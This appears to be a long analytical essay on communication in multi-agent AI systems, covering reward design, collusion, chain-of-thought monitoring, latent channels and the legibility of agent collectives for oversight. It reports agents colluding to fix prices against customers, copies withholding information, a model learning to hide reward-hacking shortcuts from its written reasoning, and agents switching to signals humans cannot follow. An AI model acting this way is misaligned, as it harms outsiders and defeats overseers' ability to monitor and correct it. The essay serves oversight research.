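In the first task, each of the four copies received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in order. A shared reward went to every copy when any of them answered correctly, while individual rewards went only to copies that answered correctly themselves. In the second task, the copies searched separate but identical mazes for an exit, which any of them could find alone. The table shows success rates (%) on new problems after training.

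| Training | Private numbers | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 93.2 | 89.6 |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 12.5 | 90.6 |
| Shared reward, no messages | impossible | 70.3 |

In the number task, teams with identical channels differed by more than 80 points. With a shared reward, most teams learned to have each copy announce its number once, right away. With individual rewards, more and more copies read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether.

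Late in training with individual rewards, copies that never sent their number were right 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for copies that did, but the silent copies' teams succeeded about six percentage points less often. A copy's number is useful only to the others, so each copy does best by listening without sending. If they all do that, none of them learns anything from the others.

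The silent copies don't seem to have reasoned their way to silence. All the copies had the same prompt, which described a single shared reward even when training rewarded them separately. In their written reasoning, the silent copies mentioned rewards or credit in only about 1 percent of turns. Some may have been distracted, since copies interrupted early by a teammate's message were much more likely never to send their own. Training had apparently built a habit that conflicted with the stated common goal. Instructions, suggested earlier as a way to give agents common interests, may not be enough if training has rewarded something else.

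Individual rewards also gave the copies less feedback to learn from, because a correct answer earned credit for one copy instead of four. That may explain part of the gap. But less feedback alone would probably have left their behaviour mostly unchanged, whereas the share that read before sending rose from about 20 to 48 percent.

In the maze, the type of reward made no detectable difference, and removing messages lowered success by 19 points. Jha and colleagues explain that reports of dead ends help each copy find the exit itself. This is plausible but incomplete, because the run ended as soon as one copy got out. With individual rewards, only that copy could earn anything, and a truthful report might help a rival escape first. The copies had begun by imitating explorers that reported every dead end, and they were already succeeding 84.9 percent of the time before the rewards were introduced.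 They may have kept sharing because 200 rounds of training were too few to remove the habit.

Both tasks used very small models, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. Larger teams also remained difficult. If each message gets through and is recorded correctly with probability *q*, a copy in a team of *N* collects all the numbers with probability *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. When *q* is 0.95, this probability is 86 percent for four copies and 46 percent for 16. A shared interest leads the copies to send their numbers, but they still need a reliable channel.

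The number-guessing test in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* changed the prompts but kept the channel and rewards the same. Only feedback to the whole group linked the ten agents. If their guesses must be whole numbers that add up to 63, for example, the agents can't all guess the same number, because the total would be a multiple of ten. They have to differ in ways that bring the total to 63.

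According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinct personas led some agents to guess consistently lower than others, and adding an instruction to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the agents were both differentiated and integrated. A few sentences in a prompt produced a kind of group-level organisation that one might have expected to need a richer channel. But the task was simple and all ten agents shared a goal, so this result doesn't show that such a prompt would settle a conflict.

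### Agreement and cooperation

A richer channel often brings agents' beliefs together, but agents can agree without cooperating, which requires them to do things for one another. Two rival sellers, for example, can agree on every fact about the market. The copies exploring the maze cooperated best when they did different things. Without messages, they tended to try the same doors in the same order and often failed when the exit was behind a later door.

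Copies of a model agree easily because they start out similar. In one of Anthropic's groups, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

Agents can also agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and gave each agent only some of the facts. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, while each also knows one different point in favour of the second. Each agent then sees the first candidate ahead by three to one, but the combined facts favour the second by four to three.

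In 400 runs per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models were correct 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts all their agents shared favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The channel could easily carry a handful of facts, and all four agents wanted the right answer. The decisive facts still didn't sway the vote in most of these groups, perhaps because an agent didn't mention its own or gave way once the others seemed to agree. So a group with shared interests and an adequate channel can still fail, which is a problem for any simple version of either view.

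The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins explored how this can happen in simulations he described in 1991 and again in his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Each simulated person was a small network whose units stood for hypotheses about a situation, such as whether another ship was approaching or moving away. Compatible hypotheses strengthened each other and incompatible ones weakened each other until the network settled on one coherent interpretation. Hutchins then linked several networks, so that belief in a hypothesis in one network strengthened the same hypothesis in the others. With stronger links, the networks agreed sooner, but they could settle on an interpretation that the evidence didn't support. Weaker links gave each network time to respond to its own evidence first.

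A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose that three agents each form a first impression that is right with probability 0.6. If they form their impressions independently and then vote, the majority is right with probability

0.6<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.648

and they all agree only 28 percent of the time. If the first to form an impression immediately persuades the other two, they always agree, but they are right only 60 percent of the time. With 15 agents, a vote would be right about 79 percent of the time, while instant persuasion would still give 60. The closer coupling has produced complete agreement by throwing away the other agents' evidence.

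A latent channel could have this effect if it passed on half-formed conclusions, as may have happened in Gazzaev and colleagues' test. A channel that passed on only the evidence should do less harm.

Telling agents to listen more wouldn't solve the problem, because some of what they hear will be false. In another test by Anthropic, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Agents needed to give the lone liar less weight in this test but a lone dissenter more weight in the hiring task, and more bandwidth carries both kinds of report equally well.

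### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation among agents may harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product over several rounds. Each bought it at a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit.

In the standard theory of such markets, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose that four sellers charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 4 on 25 sales, or 100 in total. A seller that cut its price to 13.99 would attract all the customers and earn 399, so each has a reason to undercut the rest. If they all keep doing this, the price falls close to the unit cost of 10.

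The agents avoided that outcome. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their prices. If prices range from 10.00 to 19.99, each listing carries only about 10 bits. Similar models might also arrive at similar prices without any signal, so the board may not account for all of the matching.

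This small channel was enough because the sellers expected to meet again and would all gain from high prices. Their instructions made them competitors, but the repeated game gave them a common interest against the customers. By Queller and Strassmann's scales, the cartel was more like an organism than a group of competing sellers would have been. Organismality measures harmony within the group, so a highly organismal group may still treat outsiders badly.

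A common goal set by the developer can have a similar effect. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams could get more done than single agents while behaving less ethically. To find out why, Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied ten consulting tasks and two software projects, one of them a system for prioritising patients with possible sepsis. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's.

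Giving agents more ways to communicate did not reliably help. Teams that critiqued one another's work or coordinated in a group chat did not consistently return to the standard of a single agent. Jones had more success by making one agent responsible for safety, or by having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Like a group chat, such a document is a form of communication, but it also states clearly what every agent has to look after.

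### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares messages, a shared store and a latent channel among agents with different goals and measures conflict. The clinic experiment comes closest, since some of its teams had only shared records and others also had messages, but it had no latent channel. The latent-channel studies gave all agents a common task. The central disagreement between the two views therefore remains largely untested.

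An experiment could have two copies of an open-weight model repair the family-records program, after one has read the intake code and the other the search code. In one condition, researchers would tell both copies to get the program working. In another, they would also tell each copy to make sure the group used that copy's fix. They would then vary the communication channel between the copies.

| Channel | What the receiver gets |
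|---|---|
| None | Only the changes it can see in the program |
| Messages | What the sender chooses to write |
| Shared store | Notes that either copy can post and read |
| Full transcript | Everything the sender has read and written, as text |
| Cache of findings | The sender's internal state for the code it read |
| Full cache | The same, with the sender's instructions included |
| Mismatched cache | A full cache from an unrelated repair |

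The researchers would count helpful acts, such as correcting an error in the other copy's fix, separately from harmful ones, such as deleting that fix. They would also record whether the program worked, since one copy might prevail over the other and leave the program broken. The copies would need to exchange state repeatedly in both directions, or one would only be taking over the other's notes. The agents in LatentMAS don't do this, because they pass state down a chain.

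If coupling itself unites agents, harmful acts should become rarer as the channel gets richer, even when each copy is told to favour its own fix. The cache of findings should already reduce them. If interests matter more, the cache should help the copies with a common goal but do little for the rivals, or even help them obstruct each other. As in the two-bit example, the rivals could remain rivals even when completely coupled.

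The full cache is the most interesting case because it would give each copy the other's instructions. If conflict fell with the full cache but not with the cache of findings, that would suggest the copies had stopped fighting because their goals had merged. Sharing the full transcript would show whether the same thing happens when the information is passed as text. Another useful comparison would be to put both sets of instructions in each copy's prompt and transfer nothing else.

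The experiment should also vary who controls the transfer. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender has a reason to be vague when its interests differ from the receiver's, and Jha and colleagues' copies with individual rewards learned to send nothing. If the software automatically copied each private number into every teammate's cache, even those copies should do well, because they could no longer withhold the numbers. But their task gives them no reason for conflict once everyone has the numbers. The rival repairs would show whether conflict continues after both sides know everything.

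Such a study would need about 350 runs for each combination of channel and goal, or 4,900 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent in the share of runs with sabotage. Detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent would take only about 90 runs per combination. The researchers should run a pilot first, because the small models used in most work on latent channels may not be capable of the sustained sabotage that Anthropic observed. If these models hardly fight without a channel, there will be little conflict for a richer channel to reduce.

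## Can people still follow the collective's reasoning?

Suppose the three agents repair the family-records program by making the search code follow links labelled "daughter". A year later a user enters "Beth has son David", and the program can't identify Alice as David's grandmother. The owner wants to know why the agents chose such a narrow fix.

To follow a collective's reasoning, people need to be able to read what the agents passed to one another, tell which agent contributed what, and find the real reasons for what the agents did. Together, these conditions make up the collective's legibility. A channel can meet some of them without meeting all three. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, anyone could have read the public board and seen which seller posted each price, but the board didn't show why the prices matched.

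| | Text messages | Shared store of text | Latent channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the exchange? | Yes, but it may be scattered over many conversations | Yes, mostly in one place | Only with special tools |
| Can they tell who contributed what? | Each message has a sender, but its influence may be unclear | Yes, if the store records authors and edits | Software can record who sent a cache, but merging mixes the contents |
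| Does it give the real reasons? | Only those the sender wrote down | Only those the agents posted, and an entry may be a bare result | Perhaps more of them, but nobody can reliably extract them |

The answer to the second question depends on what records a store keeps. Anthropic could calculate how much of each game file an agent had written because the code repository recorded authorship. The cleaner on Han and Zhang's blackboard improved accuracy by deleting messages, but this also erased part of the history. An owner can have both the accuracy and the full history if the software keeps a complete log that the agents don't have to read.

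### The case for human language

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that people have a rare chance to oversee AI systems that reason in words. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. An automated monitor can flag signs of misbehaviour in this text so that the software can block the action or send it to a person for review.

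This works because models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and because on hard enough problems they have to. Within a model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the last layer's results can get back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a model has 36 layers and each can do one step of an argument. A problem with 100 steps, each depending on the one before, would take three passes, so the model would have to write down at least two intermediate results. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but the limit applies to any long enough chain of steps.

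Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read those intermediate results by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do, though in principle the results could be in a private code. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or manipulated data have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

Latent thoughts weaken this argument more than a shared cache does, so they are a bigger problem for oversight of long reasoning. A cache passed between matching layers moves nothing from a later layer to an earlier one, so the receiver still has to write out long reasoning. The latent thoughts in LatentMAS carry results back to the first layer without producing a token. Ten of them would give the 36-layer model 360 steps with nothing for a monitor to read.

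Korbak and colleagues caution that monitoring has limits. Even on a hard task, the written part of the reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning, such as deleting a colleague's fix with one command.

Another advantage of text is that outsiders can understand it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents were talking in English. After each confirmed that the other was an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, which suits human listeners, but machines don't need to keep to that rate.

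Xie and Alanwar treat a language as a codebook, a table of words and meanings that a whole community maintains. A third person can follow a conversation between two speakers because all three have learned the same table. An outsider can't follow a pair that uses its own code. In experiments where people communicated by drawing, partners who gave each other feedback gradually turned their pictures into arbitrary marks that people outside the pair could not read. Verbal descriptions can shorten in a similar way. One pair first described an abstract figure as a person skating with both arms out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Agents that work together for a long time might likewise develop an English shorthand that their owner can't follow.

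Xie and Alanwar conclude that models should use language at their boundary but not in their internal processing, and they accept that this makes the processing harder to audit. Korbak and colleagues want to keep the reasoning readable too. An owner who reads only the messages could be misled. For example, when one of Anthropic's feuding copies looked for biased contest rules, its messages alone might have looked like a fair offer.

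### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has made the most detailed public statements on this question. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls reading chains of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train the reasoning to look good. It has since tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process.

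Pachocki nevertheless writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models can do more without writing anything down, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

The last reason matters most for collectives. A chain of thought is informative partly because nobody rewards the model for how the text reads. But messages to other agents are outputs, and developers have good reasons to train agents to make them clear and helpful. If an agent does more of its thinking in these messages, less of that thinking appears in the unrewarded chain of thought.

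Public concern over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra grew in September 2026. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that *The Information* had reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that runs the same layers more than once so that a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. In the example above, running all 36 layers twice would allow 72 steps per token, so the model would have to write down one intermediate result instead of two. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long problems.

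OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability." OpenAI added that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it with much less confidence in its monitoring. It attributes the decline to greater capability, not to recurrent depth or to training on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that the drop was larger than the trend in capability would predict.

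Later research at OpenAI supports part of the company's explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, but so can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

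These commitments cover only a model's own reasoning. A company could keep every chain of thought readable while its agents exchanged caches instead of text. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). A filing would help regulators notice a decline in monitorability but wouldn't prevent one.

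### When the words leave out the reasons

People can misread a collective even when all its text is in plain English, because the text may omit what drove a decision. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026) gives a measured example from a small earlier training run. That run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon.

In that run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose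 from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the training pressure caused the model to mention fewer shortcuts in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

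This kind of training is riskier for a collective than for a single agent. If developers penalised agents for telling one another about shortcuts they took, the agents might stop mentioning them. Other agents would then unknowingly build on flawed work, and the owner would lose both the original admission and the other agents' objections.

Agents' text can also leave out their reasons when nobody penalises what they write. Individual rewards had taught Jha and colleagues' silent copies to withhold their numbers, but the copies hardly ever mentioned rewards. A person who read every word would have seen that the copies were silent but would probably not have learned why.

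*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade whether a reader can follow a chain of thought and whether it covers what led to the answer. These grades are easy to obtain, but a high grade doesn't prove that the model used the stated reasoning, because an argument can be clear and complete without being the one the model used.

Korbak and colleagues suggest a test that comes closer, which is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Owners could do the same with messages, for example by replacing "daughter" with "child" in the first agent's note and rerunning the second agent several times. If the second agent made the same edit as often as before, the note probably wasn't the reason. This test uses the same logic as the mismatched-cache test, and it also helps show which agent's contribution mattered.

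### More text than anyone can read

Honest and complete text can still be useless to people if there is too much of it. The second Fermat run produced roughly two billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, the reading time would be

2,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 6,000,000 minutes = 100,000 hours

Reading the agents' output would take one person 50 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The agents produced it in 28.7 hours, so about 3,500 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. Both figures are underestimates because they assume 238 words per minute, which Xie and Alanwar give as the usual reading speed for non-fiction, and computer-checked proofs are much harder to read.

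Nobody needs to read all of it to trust the theorem, because Lean checks the proof. The difficulty is finding out how the agents behaved along the way. In a 40-hour week, one person could read 800,000 tokens, or 0.04 percent of the total. A random sample of that size would almost certainly miss a problem that appeared in one place. If the same problem appeared in 1,000 places, the sample would include at least one of them about a third of the time:

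1 − (1 − 0.0004)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.33

An AI monitor can read everything. Suppose it divides the text into two million passages of 1,000 tokens and wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand. People would have 2,000 false alarms to check, which would take 100 hours at the same reading speed. This is manageable for a project of that size, but people would be relying on the monitor to flag the right passages, and they could check only a tiny fraction of the passages it didn't flag.

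One of the best practical reasons to keep agents communicating in English is that any capable language model can read it, so an owner can choose a monitor from a different developer and compare its findings with those of another. Only the same model, or one with a suitable translator, can read a cache directly. Monitors can also look at what agents do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. When agents write less, however, the record of their actions becomes more important.

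### Translating latent messages

An ordinary cache adds no information to the text an agent has read and written, so that text is the best translation of the cache. If the software kept the text, the owner could see that the label "daughter" was in the first agent's context, but not whether the second agent attended to it.

Latent thoughts are harder, because no text corresponds to them. A copy could repeat them, but that wouldn't make them readable.

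The simplest tool uses the table with which a model scores possible next tokens. The software could apply this table to each latent thought and show the highest-scoring words. One thought might give "daughter" a probability of 0.5, "child" 0.3 and "link" 0.1. The owner would learn that the agent was considering two labels, a detail that a short note might have omitted. But the list shows only which words the model was likely to write next, and a hidden state can contain much more.

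Another approach is to give the state to a copy and ask it questions. Cheng and colleagues' registry test shows that a copy can report what the sender read, but gives no evidence that it can report the sender's reasoning. When the copy was given the cache from a different question, it usually treated that cache as the right one, so it might repeat false content without warning.

Researchers could instead train a separate model as a translator, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests for reasoning that people can no longer read. It is hard to check whether the translation is right. Researchers can compare the translator's description of a passage the agent has read with the passage itself, but a latent thought has no readable original. They could test whether the translation predicts what the receiving agent does. If the translator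 reports that the sending agent has settled on "daughter", researchers could alter the state until the translation changes to "child", pass the altered state on, and see whether the receiver edits the code accordingly.

A translation might also leave out a great deal, since most of a hidden state's features were lost when it was passed through text in Wenzel's experiment. The lost features may mostly have concerned wording, which an owner could do without, but nobody could be certain that none were important. Simple classifiers do better at narrower questions, such as which concept is under discussion, but they can detect only the categories that researchers thought to train them on. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that can see a model's internal state as well as its written reasoning.

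Hybrid protocols avoid part of the problem by using both text and latent messages. Liu describes them converging on text for final answers and justifications, where people need to oversee the result, and latent messages for signals between agents, which the user doesn't need to see. But the owner may not know in advance which signals will matter. The label "daughter" looked like an intermediate detail until the program failed a year later. The agent that writes the final justification may not be able to help, because after a merger the attention formula doesn't mark which findings came from another agent.

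Alternatively, each agent could send a written note along with its cache. If the note covered everything relevant, writing it would use many of the tokens that the latent channel was supposed to save, although the receiver could start work before the note was finished. If the note was short, people would see only a summary of what the receiver acted on.

Sending a cache also creates risks that someone reading only the visible messages would not see. *LCGuard* points out that a cache can disclose private context that no visible message mentions. Beheshti and Xu (2026) write in *KVMARK* that someone can also alter a cache while the visible message still looks normal.

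Beheshti and Xu address this by marking each agent's cache so that the operator can check who produced it and whether anyone has changed it. In their tests this worked reliably and had no significant effect on accuracy. The marks identify the sender of a cache, but not the agent whose finding decided the outcome. To investigate that, researchers can remove one agent's contribution and see whether the outcome changes. Beheshti and Xu cite a study in which removing a single specialist's hidden state made nearly half of the correct answers wrong. People can therefore sometimes learn that an agent's message mattered even if they can't read it.

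### Whether coupling itself is to blame

How closely agents are coupled can vary separately from the medium they use to communicate. The most closely coupled agents in this account exchange caches, which people can't read, but closer coupling doesn't have to make their reasoning harder to follow.

| | Text | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| **Looser coupling** | An occasional note | An occasional latent message |
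| **Closer coupling** | A shared store, or full transcripts | Caches exchanged after every step |

If two copies of a model share their full transcripts, they can be as closely coupled as if they shared ordinary caches, because each can rebuild the other's cache from the text. People can read the transcripts but not the caches. Two agents that exchange a single latent message are only loosely coupled, but their owner can't read that message.

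A shared store can even make the exchange easier to follow. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each post a 200-token note, a person could read every note once in about ten hours. If the agents sent private messages instead, the owner might have to search up to 499,500 separate conversations. The store couples the agents more closely than scattered messages would, but it also gives people one place to look. The loss of readability therefore seems to come mainly from the medium rather than from close coupling.

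Close coupling makes it harder to work out which agent contributed what, even when they communicate in plain text. Suppose an agent makes an edit after reading 20 notes, and the author of each note had read 20 others, whose authors had each read 20 more. Up to 8,000 chains of influence could lead to that edit. If the store logs what each agent retrieved, the owner can list the chains but can't tell which ones mattered. Removing a note and running the agents again might show its effect, but agents don't act the same way each time, so the owner would need many runs for each note.

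Whether the text gives the real reasons depends more on training than on coupling. In Google's training run, a single model working alone learned to leave its shortcuts out of the text. Coupling through text might expose more of the reasons. An agent that has read both halves of the broken program can connect "daughter" and "child" internally and make the edit. If two agents have each read one half and can exchange only text, one has to write the label down before the other can use it. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument about layers. When information can get from one place to another only through words, people have a chance to find it in the text.

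That advantage lasts only as long as the words keep their ordinary meanings. Agents that have worked together for weeks might need only a few characters to convey what once took a sentence, as the people in the drawing experiments did. Owners could check whether this has happened by occasionally asking a new agent from a different developer to explain the notes. If the new agent can't explain them, people probably can't understand them either.
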